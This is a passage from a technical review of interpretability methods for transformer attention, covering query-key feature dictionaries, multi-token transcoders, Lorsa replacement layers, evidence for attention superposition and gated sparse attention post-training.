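1. Two sparse networks with 2,400 features each read the normalised residual stream. One predicts the queries of all the layer's heads and the other predicts the keys. The main loss is the KL divergence between the original attention pattern and the pattern that the predicted queries and keys produce, plus a penalty on active features.
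2. The researchers then multiplied the coefficient of every feature pair in every head by an adjustable number, initially 1. These numbers form a mask, and training pushes as many of them as possible to zero while keeping the pattern accurate.

The first stage also used two auxiliary losses, one combining predicted queries with original keys and the other combining original queries with predicted keys. Without them, the two networks could learn any rotated version of the queries and keys, because rotating both leaves the scores unchanged.

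With $z_a$ and $y_c$ for the activations of query and key features, and leaving out biases and the factor $\sqrt d$, the score in head $h$ during the second stage is

$$s^h_{ij} = \sum_{a,\,c} z_a^{(i)}\; m^h_{ac}\,\big(p^h_a \cdot r^h_c\big)\; y_c^{(j)}$$

Here $p^h_a$ is the vector that query feature $a$ writes into the head's queries, $r^h_c$ is the corresponding vector for key feature $c$, and $m^h_{ac}$ is the mask. If $m^h_{ac}$ is zero, the two features don't interact in that head.

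Only 14 to 20 features were active at a time on each side, so two tokens involve about 200 to 400 feature pairs even before masking. Masking removed more than 99.9% of the 69 million entries, leaving 25,000 to 51,000 per layer, or roughly 2,000 to 4,000 per head. When the researchers put the reconstructed patterns back into the model, it kept almost all the performance it would lose without the original patterns. That loss is fairly small, so the test is less demanding than it sounds.

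The sparsity figure also needs correcting, because between 80 and 95% of the features in each dictionary were never active. In layer 6, for instance, only 157 query features and 256 key features remained in use. Masking pairs that include an inactive feature has no effect. The researchers estimate that the mask removed 80 to 90% of the pairs of active features.

They suggest that attention layers may use surprisingly few of the features in the residual stream. A brief early comparison supports this, as networks trained to reconstruct queries and keys directly needed about 16,000 features to produce similarly good patterns. But the researchers also suspected that these networks were poorly trained, and hadn't used the standard technique for reviving inactive features.

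Some of the pairs made sense. In layer 10, two heads known from the John and Mary task, one that copies names and one that suppresses copying, had the same strongest pair. The pair's key feature is active on names, and its query feature is active where a name is likely to come next. A second query feature, for titles that precede names, also paired with the name feature, though one of the heads did not respond equally to the two query features. This may help explain why GPT-2 small has several name-copying heads, if each specialises in different contexts.

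The dictionary also explained one query feature that was active on a large share of tokens and looked meaningless from the examples where it was most active. One of its strongest key partners was active only on the marker that opens the text, so the feature seems to direct heads to their attention sink. Many other features and pairs remained hard to interpret, and the researchers warn that interpreting pairs from examples can easily produce false positives.

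### One partner for each feature

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried a stricter design called QK diagonalisation, in which each query feature interacts only with its corresponding key feature. Their earlier multi-token transcoders described what attention layers move but took the attention patterns from the original heads. QK diagonalisation was meant to explain those patterns. They describe the results as preliminary.

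The method sends a head's query and key vectors through separate encoders, $f$ and $g$, and computes

$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_n f_n(q_i)\, g_n(k_j), \qquad \hat A_{ij} = \frac{e^{\hat s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\hat s_{im}}}$$

Training minimises the squared error between $\hat A$ and the original attention pattern, so differences between very low scores hardly matter. Several penalties keep the query features, key features and their products sparse.

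A dictionary of 2,400 diagonal features has 2,400 possible interactions, compared with 5.76 million if every query feature could interact with every key feature. A person can examine each interaction on its own, without a mask. However, a query feature with three distinct key partners has to appear in the dictionary three times.

Unlike singular value decomposition, diagonalisation can use more feature pairs than the head has dimensions, and their directions need not be orthogonal. But it simplifies the attention score only if few features are active at once, because the score is already an exact sum of 64 or 128 products, one for each coordinate of the query and key.

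Jermyn and colleagues struggled to meet this standard. With rank-1 features, they found it hard to reduce the normalised squared error to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below the head dimension. In almost every variant they tried, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many features the dictionary contained. Unlike with autoencoders, adding features did not reduce the error at a given level of sparsity.

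In experiments on single heads, the other features were usually inactive or very rarely active. When the team trained one dictionary on all the heads in a layer, the others were active but tended to cancel out, with half adding to the scores and half subtracting from them. This puzzled the team, because training penalises active features and these features brought no improvement.

The induction features were usually interpretable and often matched more than repeated tokens. Some supported induction on surnames, on syllables starting with C or K, or on words for directions. Induction also suits the method's design. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that an induction head's QK circuit should give a roughly diagonal matrix, because each query token has its own partner, the key feature for "preceded by this token". Behaviours in which many query features share many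 key features fit the design less well, which could be one reason why the dictionary found so few of them.

### Wrong features or poor training

Jermyn and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure. A reasonable number of rank-1 features may be unable to model how attention patterns form, or something in the training set-up may have prevented the method from finding a good dictionary. They suspected that rank-1 features were the problem and turned to features of higher rank, which use matrices instead of vectors as encoders:

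$$\hat s_{ij} = \sum_n \big(F_n\, q_i\big) \cdot \big(G_n\, k_j\big)$$

Rank-1 features can still make up a behaviour of rank 2 or more, because diagonalisation adds their scores before the softmax. This avoids the problem that arises when separate rank-1 heads each have their own softmax. The two matches in the "Mary Sue" example from Kamath and colleagues, for instance, could be two features. Rank becomes a problem when it requires too many features. Matching an item's identity takes 9 or 10 dimensions in the heads that Lee and colleagues studied. To match that identity, a rank-1 dictionary would need about ten features active at once or a separate feature for every item, whereas a single rank-10 feature could match it.

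The results so far fit both explanations, since a dictionary would stop improving with size if rank-1 features were unsuitable or if training got stuck. Training the method on an artificial head built from known rank-1 features could help separate the two explanations. If the method failed to find those features, the training would be at fault. Finding them would make a general training fault less likely, although training might still fail on real heads. A second test could start training on a real head from a dictionary that already reproduces the head's attention pattern, to see whether the sparsity penalties can simplify the dictionary without raising the error.

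A fair comparison of rank-1 and high-rank features would count active dimensions instead of active features. A feature whose rank equals the head dimension can copy the whole QK circuit, so one active feature would give a perfect match and explain nothing. If rank-5 features reached a lower error than rank-1 features with the same number of active dimensions, that would support the team's suspicion.

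The earlier dictionary for GPT-2 small raises a third possibility, that limiting each feature to one partner causes more trouble than limiting each interaction to rank 1. Its feature pairs are also rank-1 interactions, yet it reproduced attention patterns well with 14 to 20 active features on each side. Those features could combine in hundreds of ways for any two tokens, while 20 active diagonal features allow at most 20 interactions. The two projects measured accuracy differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

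No results for high-rank diagonalisation seem to have been published since. In Anthropic's later work on attention, Kamath and colleagues instead used features from the residual stream, and Luger and colleagues examined whole heads.

### Describing attention with rules

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* returns to existing autoencoders for a head's inputs but adds what the head writes. It describes each feature in the head's output by the pairs of tokens or features that activate it, and distinguishes three kinds of rule:

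- A skip-gram rule promotes an output when a key feature appears somewhere before a query feature. After the name of a Canadian city, for example, "speaks" might promote "English".
- An absence rule describes the effect of a distractor. "Montreal" before "speaks" would make "English" less likely.
- A counting rule depends on how often a feature appears, or on whether it appears more often than another.

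To find skip-gram rules for an output feature, the method takes the 100 key features that promote it most through the OV circuit. It pairs each one with the 100 query features that have the highest QK coefficients for that key feature, which gives 10,000 candidate pairs. It then ranks the pairs either by their weights or by a gradient computed on a small set of texts. The output feature counts as active if the text contains any of the top pairs.

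The paper reports that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and were still harder to predict. The gradient ranking found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but it also produced more false positives.

The test was fairly easy. For each feature, the rules had to distinguish the 100 texts where it was most active from 100 where it was inactive, with half of each group held back for evaluation. They didn't have to predict moderate activations, where competition for attention could matter most. The rules also make for a long description of a head, since each output feature needs a list of 100.

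Skip-gram rules leave out the softmax because they depend only on whether both features are present. Absence rules capture some of the competition that the softmax creates, but it is unclear how common they are. The paper gives the share of features with a distractor as over a quarter, over a third and a majority in different places, and these figures may not all cover the same layers.

Counting rules come from competition in the softmax. In the first layer, the researchers found an output feature that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. A head can count by using the first token as an attention sink. If each "games" has the same score as the first token and the head ignores everything else, the total attention on "games" is 0.50 for one copy, 0.67 for two, 0.75 for three and 0.80 for four. No single pair of features explains the increase, because the QK coefficient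 is the same for every copy.

The paper describes only a few counting rules and has no automatic method for extracting them. Rules in later layers are also harder to state in words, because the input features no longer correspond to single tokens. The researchers doubt that features trained to reconstruct the residual stream are the best units for describing attention. They suggest learning the input features together with the attention features, with a penalty that favours short rules, and cite Anthropic's preliminary work as a step in that direction.

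## Replacing an attention layer with sparse units

With the dictionaries of query-key features, researchers leave a model's heads in place and try to explain their patterns. Researchers have also tried to replace the whole attention layer with thousands of units, only a few of which are active at any token, much as transcoders replace an MLP layer. Their four designs differ mainly in where the attention patterns come from.

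| Design | Source of the attention patterns | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | The original heads, which have already applied them | One direction in the layer's output |
| Multi-token transcoder | Fixed mixtures of the original heads' patterns | One direction to read and one to write |
| Attention replacement layer | New heads | A whole head, with a penalty on its rank |
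| Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) | New QK circuits that groups of units share | One direction to read and one to write |

Only the replacement layer and Lorsa compute patterns of their own, so only they could show why a model attends where it does.

### Autoencoders on attention outputs

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can describe what an attention layer writes. Let $y_i$ be the layer's output at position $i$, which is the sum of its heads' outputs, and let $e_a$ be the direction that feature $a$ reads. Apart from a bias, the feature's input before its threshold is

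$$e_a \cdot y_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(e_a \cdot W^h_{OV}\, x_j\big)$$

A researcher can therefore work out how much each head and each earlier token contributed to the feature. The attention weights $A^h_{ij}$ come from the original model, and the autoencoder does not explain them.

Jermyn and colleagues found such features broadly interpretable. Some stand for induction and others for succession, such as going from "Monday" to "Tuesday". When they added the features to attribution graphs, the new nodes showed at which layer and position attention acted, which the edges of a transcoder graph do not show. This helped less than they had expected, because the new nodes often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

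The autoencoder's features also have no fixed connection to particular heads, since the heads that contribute to a feature vary from prompt to prompt. Each feature is active only at the position that receives the information, so a researcher cannot look up the texts in which a token sends it. The autoencoder's main advantage is convenience, because it can train on one token at a time, while a multi-token transcoder needs whole passages.

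### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer the multi-token transcoder, which learns what to move and which heads should move it at the same time. It has three steps:

1. At every position $j$, an encoder computes how active each feature is: $f_{a,j} = \text{ReLU}(e_a \cdot x_j + b_a)$.
2. Each feature has its own mixture of the original heads' patterns, which moves its activation to other positions:

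$$M^a_{ij} = \ell^0_a\,\delta_{ij} + \sum_h \ell^h_a A^h_{ij}, \qquad z_{a,i} = \sum_{j \le i} M^a_{ij}\, f_{a,j}$$

3. At the destination, a decoder adds up the features' directions: $\hat y_i = \sum_a z_{a,i}\, d_a$.

The numbers $\ell^h_a$ are the feature's head loadings. Kamath and colleagues use the same term for a head's contribution to one edge on one prompt, but here the loadings are trained weights that are the same for every text. The term with $\delta_{ij}$ keeps part of the activation at the same position, so a feature can also act as an MLP unit.

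Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat y_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{a,j} f_{a,j} + \lambda_2 \sum_{a,j} \max\big(0,\, -(e_a \cdot x_j + b_a)\big)$$

The target $y_i$ is either the attention layer's output or the whole residual stream after the layer. The second term keeps the number of active features small. The third, weighted by a much smaller constant, penalises negative inputs to the threshold, which stops features from becoming permanently inactive.

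Loadings can be negative, so a feature can attend in a way that no single head does. Suppose a query can attend to the first token of the text and two other tokens, P and Q.

| | First token | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Head 1 minus head 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A feature with loadings of 1 and −1 on the two heads moves information only from P if it is inactive on the first token, although neither head separates P from Q in this way.

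The team trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising tokens, such as the few 2s in a list of 1s or the point where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction, and several often had nearly identical loadings. Other groups with similar loadings dealt with delimiters or the current token's place in a sentence. Many features also attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. The team does not know what these are for, but suggests that they might detect changes between tokens.

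In another experiment, Jermyn and colleagues tested whether it helps to learn features jointly with how attention moves them. They trained an autoencoder without regard to attention, then moved each of its features through a single head. They compared these features with multi-token transcoder features that were also limited to one head each. The autoencoder's features were much harder to interpret. Their error was somewhat lower when very few were active, but otherwise about the same or much higher. If what a head copies and where it attends belong together, features trained only to describe the residual stream may be poor units for describing attention.

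The multi-token transcoder does not explain why head 1 attends to P and Q or why head 2 does not attend to P, because it takes each $A^h_{ij}$ from the original run, as an attribution graph with frozen patterns does.

### The attention replacement layer

Before the multi-token transcoder, the same team had tried to answer every question at once. It trained a new attention layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same outputs from the same inputs, so that each new head would be one attention feature. A penalty on each head kept the heads simple:

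$$\big(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_*\; \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is used in place of rank, which takes only integer values and so provides no useful gradient for training. The norm takes a lot of computation, but when a matrix is a product, as $W_{QK}$ is, penalising the squared entries of its two factors leads to the same minima.

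The limits on $\beta$ determine which behaviours share a head. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and let every nonzero singular value be 1. Three unrelated skip-gram rules, each with rank-1 circuits, have a total penalty of 3 in separate heads and $(3 \times 3)^{0.75}$, or about 5.2, in one head, so the penalty favours separating them. An induction head with rank 4 in both circuits has a penalty of $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$. Dividing its output among four heads, each with the full QK circuit and one output direction, raises the total to $4 \times 4^{0.75}$, or about 11.3, so the penalty favours keeping it whole. With $\beta = 0.5$, separating the rules would not lower the penalty, and with $\beta = 1$, dividing the induction head would not raise it.

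Some heads in the new layer did implement single skip-gram rules, and others seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this is most likely because they had not optimised the training well. They found it hard to scale the layer efficiently to many heads. They also had to choose among several loss functions and many settings, with no clear measure for comparing the results. They believe the approach can probably be made to work, though not easily. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether attention layers consist of such simple heads.

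### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, also train new attention circuits but fix the rank of each unit's output at 1 from the start. They belong to OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University, and call their design Lorsa. It computes its output in four steps:

1. Each QK circuit $g$ computes queries, keys and scores in the usual way and applies a softmax to get a pattern $A^g_{ij}$.
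2. Each unit $a$ reads one number from every token, $v_{a,j} = w_a \cdot x_j$, and averages these numbers using the pattern of its circuit: $z_{a,i} = \sum_{j \le i} A^{g(a)}_{ij}\, v_{a,j}$.
3. At each position, Lorsa keeps the $K$ units with the largest $z_{a,i}$ and sets the rest to zero.
4. The remaining units write to the output: $\hat y_i = \sum_{a \in S_i} z_{a,i}\, o_a$, where $S_i$ is the set of units kept at position $i$ and $o_a$ is the direction that unit $a$ writes.

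The loss is the mean squared error between $\hat y_i$ and the original layer's output. It needs no sparsity penalty, because the third step fixes the number of active units. The products $A^{g(a)}_{ij}\, v_{a,j}$, which He and colleagues call a unit's z pattern, show which tokens activated that unit.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
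| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Dimensions of each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

Units share QK circuits to save parameters. In Pythia, giving each unit its own 64-dimensional circuit would take 64 times as many query and key parameters as sharing does. With sharing, a unit needs no more parameters than one with its own rank-1 QK circuit, and the whole Lorsa layer has eight times as many parameters as the original attention layer.

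He and colleagues would have preferred rank-1 QK circuits too. They tested lower-dimensional circuits in Pythia-160M, using more separate circuits as the dimension shrank to keep the number of parameters constant. Performance fell severely once the circuits had fewer dimensions than the original heads, with contexts of both 256 and 1,024 tokens. It also fell when there were fewer separate circuits than original heads.

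This is the most direct evidence so far that a sum of low-rank heads cannot easily reproduce a trained attention layer, as Luger and colleagues suspected. The theorem of Amsel and colleagues applies to a specially chosen function, whereas this experiment used a real language model. Each Lorsa circuit has its own softmax, so splitting one circuit into several leads to the tied scores described earlier. The experiment cannot rule out that low-rank circuits are merely harder to train.

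### How well Lorsa works

Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the attention output unexplained when its QK circuits started training from random values, and 11.2% when they started from the original heads' circuits. Keeping the original circuits fixed throughout training left 12.4% unexplained. He and colleagues infer that Lorsa learns something the original circuits do not contain. But fixing the circuits adds only about one percentage point of unexplained variance, so most of the reconstruction does not require new attention patterns.

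The interpretability test had GPT-4o explain each Lorsa unit from eight passages and then predict its behaviour in eight others, half of them chosen at random. Activations and z patterns were tested separately, and the scores were compared with those of autoencoders of the same size on Pythia's attention outputs. Lorsa scored significantly higher in six of the 24 comparisons across the layers and significantly lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. At the 5% level, about one comparison in 24 would look significant by chance. Lorsa's units therefore seem about as interpretable as the autoencoders' features, though both scored lower in deeper layers.

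Many units are narrow versions of known attention heads. In Pythia, separate units perform induction for last names, for abbreviations and for the word "you". Others expand or form acronyms, continue number sequences, suppress copying or attend to the first token as a sink. In the conference version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) also report induction units that match characters instead of whole tokens. In Llama, some units attend from every later token in a passage back to words about the passage's topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. He and colleagues suggest that these units keep the topic available for later predictions.

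In the clearest example, Llama-3.1-8B is given "36+62=", and six Lorsa units in two layers move information about the numbers to the equals sign. Each unit responds to a simple property of one number.

| Number | Properties the three units respond to | Only number that fits |
|---|---|---|
| First | From 27 to 43; ends in 4, 5 or 6; ends in 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | From 55 to 99; from 38 to 63; ends in 2 | 62 |

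He et al. worked out these properties from each unit's activity on all pairs of numbers up to 100. No single unit identifies a number, but three together do. This adds detail to a step that the attribution graph for 36 and 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku did not explain. The properties also depend on the operation. The unit that responds to second numbers ending in 2 during addition responds to 2 or 12 during multiplication, so a label taken from one operation would be wrong for the other. Original heads have the same problem.

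For circuit analysis, Lorsa has an advantage over autoencoders on attention outputs because each Lorsa unit has exactly one attention score to explain. An autoencoder's feature may combine contributions from several heads, each with its own QK circuit. However, in their early attempts, He et al. failed to find units whose queries or keys depended on the output of other units, as an induction head's keys depend on a previous-token head. They had more success in a two-layer toy transformer in which Lorsa and transcoders together replaced every layer, where they report clean circuits across the whole model.

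Most Lorsa units are never active, as with autoencoders trained on attention outputs. According to *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software page, the team later traced such inactive features mainly to the low rank of attention outputs. If the outputs occupy only some of the residual stream's dimensions, units that start out pointing elsewhere have little chance to become useful. The team therefore initialises units in the dimensions that the layer uses.

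Lorsa's errors and the autoencoders' errors also tend to occur on the same tokens and point in similar directions. The two methods may therefore miss the same information, in which case adding Lorsa would not recover it.

### The evidence for attention superposition

Multi-token transcoders and Lorsa both allow one behaviour to involve several of the original heads, which is useful only if models spread behaviours across heads.

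An Anthropic toy model from 2024 showed that attention behaviours can be spread across heads, by fitting five known behaviours into two heads. Evidence from language models is less direct. He et al. note that earlier researchers failed to interpret over 90% of the heads in GPT-2, and that many autoencoder features on attention outputs draw on several heads. But a head can also be hard to interpret because it has several behaviours of its own.

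Jermyn and colleagues looked for superposition by training multi-token transcoders whose features could each use only one head. These transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features as unrestricted ones to reach the same error. Their features also looked worse and more often attended between tokens with no apparent connection. The team considers this moderate evidence for superposition.

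The result has another possible explanation. Suppose two induction heads both copy "you", one from nearby text and the other from far back. An ordinary multi-token transcoder can use one feature for both heads, but the restricted version needs two. Both are active whenever "you" appears, so the number of active features doubles even though each head is easy to interpret.

Lorsa provides similar evidence. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues calculated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa unit. About half of the units got 90% of their output from a single head, a quarter needed two heads, and a quarter needed three or more. The paper's main text, however, gives the share of units spread across several heads as only about 25%. The induction unit for "you" was divided almost equally between two heads, both already recognisable as induction heads. A unit may also appear spread across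 heads because Lorsa has merged two behaviours that the model keeps separate.

Behaviours may also be spread across layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the value vectors from layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model, which contain its clearest induction heads, and compared it with separate autoencoders for the two layers. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features to reach the same error. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower.

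They call this significant evidence for representations that span layers, but it does not show that the layers move information together. Value vectors are linear projections of the residual stream, which carries much of its content unchanged from layer 4 to layer 10. A joint autoencoder can encode that content once, even if the heads in the two layers use it for unrelated purposes. The comparison may also favour the joint autoencoder. The team added the errors of the separate autoencoders and divided by $\sqrt 2$. If these errors are shares of variance and the layers have equal variance, they should be averaged, and dividing by $\sqrt 2$ instead of 2 overstates their combined error by 41%.

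In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues wrote that they had become more confident that models have attention superposition, both within and across layers. A year later, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, wrote that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. These statements are compatible because the two groups used different standards. The experiments with restricted transcoders show that some features can be described more compactly with several heads, while Luger and colleagues want a specific behaviour that no single head reveals.

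Heads that track the length of a line do not meet this standard because, although they carry out a complex computation together, each is interpretable on its own. The induction unit for "you" fails for the same reason. Luger and colleagues would also like to find a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active. They doubt that existing toy models, including Anthropic's, reproduce what happens in real heads.

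To look for an example, one could take a multi-token transcoder feature with large loadings on several heads and examine each head on ordinary text. If the feature's pattern made sense but the heads' patterns did not, and disabling the heads together removed the behaviour, that would be much stronger evidence than a lower count of active features.

### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced what it calls complete replacement models in *Bridging the Attention Gap*. These combine Lorsa with transcoders, so that sparse units replace both the attention and the MLP layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could now generate graphs from such a model of Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia. Their example adds attention units to the graph for the familiar prompt about Dallas and Austin.

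Making attention units into nodes simplifies the edges. Let unit $a$ at position $j$ have activation $z_a$ and write $d_a$. Leaving out normalisation, its contribution to a Lorsa unit $b$ at position $i$ is

$$z_a\; A^{g(b)}_{ij}\,\big(w_b \cdot d_a\big)$$

and the Lorsa unit's contribution to a later transcoder unit $c$ at position $i$ is $z_b\,(e_c \cdot o_b)$. Unlike in the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, each edge takes a single direct path through the residual stream, because information can move between positions only through a Lorsa unit, which appears in the graph.

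The attention weight in the edge formula is still a number from one run, so Neuronpedia adds QK tracing to explain it. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, from Neuronpedia, describes two lists for each Lorsa unit. The first contains the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to the unit's attention, and the second contains the largest "marginal" contributors. The pairs work as in the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues, except that the features are the units of earlier layers.

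A feature's marginal contribution usually means the sum of its contributions across all its partners. Summing shortens the list, but it can hide the difference between tokens. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the query feature "name comes next" contributes 1 to the score for "Sally" by matching "first name" and 5 through the key-side bias. The 5 cancels in the softmax because it is added to every token's score. If the bias is included, however, the feature's marginal contribution is 6, twice the contribution of the match between "Aunt" and "name of an aunt".

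QK tracing also explains Lorsa's attention score, which may differ from the scores in the original model because Lorsa's loss compares only outputs, not attention patterns. If two tokens carry the same information, Lorsa could attend to one and the original model to the other without affecting the loss. A researcher could check the explanation by steering the original heads' QK circuits, as Kamath and colleagues did, and measuring whether those heads' attention changes as QK tracing predicts.

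The graphs also need heavy pruning. Neuronpedia lists the Qwen Lorsas as having about 16,000 units per layer, with 64 active at a time. Across the model's 28 layers, that is up to 1,792 active attention units per token, or almost 36,000 for a 20-token prompt, not counting transcoder units.

Replacing every layer accurately is harder than replacing one. A single Lorsa layer leaves about 11% of the variance unexplained when it receives the original model's activations. In a complete replacement model without error terms, each layer's inputs would also contain the errors of all earlier layers. Without error terms, Ameisen and colleagues matched only half of their model's top predictions, even though they kept the original attention layers. Error terms can restore the exact output on one prompt, but they may then dominate the graph, as they did when Kamath and colleagues added attention features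 to transcoder graphs.

### Does it help to give each unit one output direction?

Luger and colleagues favour rank-1 outputs because units that each write one direction could in principle separate the behaviours of a polysemantic head. They could also bring together in one unit a behaviour spread over several heads, because the heads' contributions still add up to one direction in the layer's output.

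They also object that these units break up behaviours with many output directions, such as copying and succession, which may be easier to understand whole. An induction head can copy almost any word, but Lorsa splits it into units for particular words and kinds of word. One of the Qwen units on Neuronpedia copies only the word "from". Another, labelled "say 'replace'", promotes "replace", "replacement", "substitution" and the Chinese word for "replace". A graph containing one of these units explains one prediction but does not show the general rule, which is to copy whatever followed the earlier match.

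The penalty in Anthropic's replacement layer would not have split the induction head. Lorsa uses rank-1 outputs so that each unit reads and writes one or a few features, as transcoder units do. This also keeps the edges in a complete replacement model simple.

A researcher may be able to group the features or units behind one behaviour afterwards. Multi-token transcoder features for induction have similar head loadings, and Lorsa units for one behaviour may share a QK circuit. He et al. found that units with the same QK circuit often have related but distinct functions, but in other cases they saw no clear connection, so a shared circuit is only a hint that units belong together.

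Giving every unit the same larger rank would not solve the problem either. Jermyn and colleagues clustered multi-token transcoder features with similar head loadings and found that cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, however many clusters they asked for. If attention behaviours were either narrow rules or broad copying, there should instead have been many small clusters and a few large ones. They got a similar result with an autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers, and suggest trying multi-token transcoders with units of many different ranks.

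The critics and the designers agree, however, about the QK side. Luger and colleagues point out that all these methods still rely on high-rank QK circuits, and He and colleagues call their own failure to obtain independent or low-rank QK units a significant limitation. They add that some behaviours may need several QK dimensions, since an induction head has to match many different preceding tokens. A Lorsa unit may therefore have an output that a person can describe in a few words, but a condition for attending that is as complicated as an original head's.

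Luger and colleagues suggest trying these methods on a few early heads that people already understand. A good decomposition should separate the three behaviours of the line-width head. The answer-selection head would be a harder test, because it may have a single high-rank behaviour, which a method with rank-1 outputs would have to split across many units.

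## Training models to attend to few tokens

Researchers can use QK attributions and sparse replacement layers to look for a simpler description of a trained model's attention. They can also change the model itself. If each head attended to only a few tokens, researchers would have far fewer attention weights to explain with any method.

The main attempt to make existing language models attend to few tokens is sparse post-training, which trains a finished model further until most of its connections between tokens are gone. Draye and colleagues introduced it in December 2025 and have since revised and retitled their paper, which has also appeared as *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

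### Gates that close connections

Because softmax weights never reach zero, a model can easily work around a penalty on them. If the penalty lowers a weight from 0.1 to 0.001, the head can make the value vector a hundred times larger and send the same information as before, which it could not do if the weight were exactly zero.

Sparse post-training therefore gives every connection a gate $G_{ij}$ that is either open (1) or closed (0):

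$$G_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} G_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the dot product of query and key into the probability that the gate is open. Random sampling has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax trick. The penalty applies to the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ over all pairs of tokens. Unlike the sum of the softmax weights, which is fixed, this number can fall until closing more gates would harm the model's performance too much.

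The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so the method adds no parameters and can start from a pretrained model. They also use the dot product before it is divided by $\sqrt d$, so most are nearly deterministic. With 64 dimensions, an attention score of 0.5 corresponds to a dot product of 4 and opens the gate with probability 0.982, while a score of −0.5 opens it with probability 0.018.

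As a result, the absolute level of a score matters. Adding a constant to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax weights unchanged but can open closed gates. An explanation of why a gate is open must therefore include the bias terms that cancel in a softmax.

### Other rules that produce zeros

Several other rules also produce weights of exactly zero:

- Top-k attention keeps the $k$ highest scores for each query and applies the softmax to those alone.
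- Sparsemax, from 2016, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold so that the remaining weights sum to one.
- Entmax, from 2019, is a family of functions that includes softmax and sparsemax as special cases, with a parameter $\alpha$ of 1 and 2 respectively.
- Clipped softmax, one of several alternatives that *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes, stretches the softmax weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then cuts off whatever falls outside it.

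The table compares them for three tokens with scores of 1, 0.5 and −1. The last row assumes that each gate takes its more likely value in a head with 64 dimensions.

| Rule | Score 1 | Score 0.5 | Score −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 1 |
| Top-k, with $k = 2$ | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparsemax | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 1 |
| Entmax, with $\alpha = 1.5$ | 0.674 | 0.326 | 0 | 1 |
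| Clipped softmax, stretched to start at −0.1 | 0.532 | 0.283 | 0 | 0.815 |
| Softmax with gates | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0 | 0.922 |

Under top-k, sparsemax and entmax, the attention weights still sum to one, so a head cannot switch off and may still need an attention sink. The gates act after the softmax and the remaining weights are not rescaled, so a head writes exactly zero for a query if all of that query's gates are closed.

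Sinks became rarer in the gated version of GPT-2. In the original model, heads give a large share of their attention to the first token in all but the early layers. In the gated model, they do so mainly in the first three layers and hardly at all from the sixth onwards. This fits Ran-Milo's argument that sinks arise because attention weights must add up to a fixed sum.

However, a token with a closed gate still counts in the softmax's denominator. If the third score in the example falls from −1 to −2, nothing changes under top-k, sparsemax or entmax, but the two open connections in the last row rise to 0.604 and 0.366. Gates therefore reduce the number of tokens that send information to a position, but not the number that affect how much arrives.

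Draye and colleagues instead object to top-k attention because a good value of $k$ is hard to choose, and too low a value harms the model. A fixed $k$ also prevents heads from attending to more tokens in some contexts than in others. Sparsemax and entmax let the number of tokens vary, but neither by itself pushes a model to use as few connections as it can.

### Trading connections against loss

How many connections a model can lose depends on how much worse its predictions may become. Draye and colleagues set this limit in advance and minimise the number of open gates subject to it:

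$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|G_l| \quad \text{such that} \quad L \le \tau$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $|G_l|$ for the number of open gates in layer $l$, $L$ for the next-token loss and $\tau$ for the target. In practice they solve

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_\theta \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|G_l| + \lambda\,(L - \tau)\Big]$$

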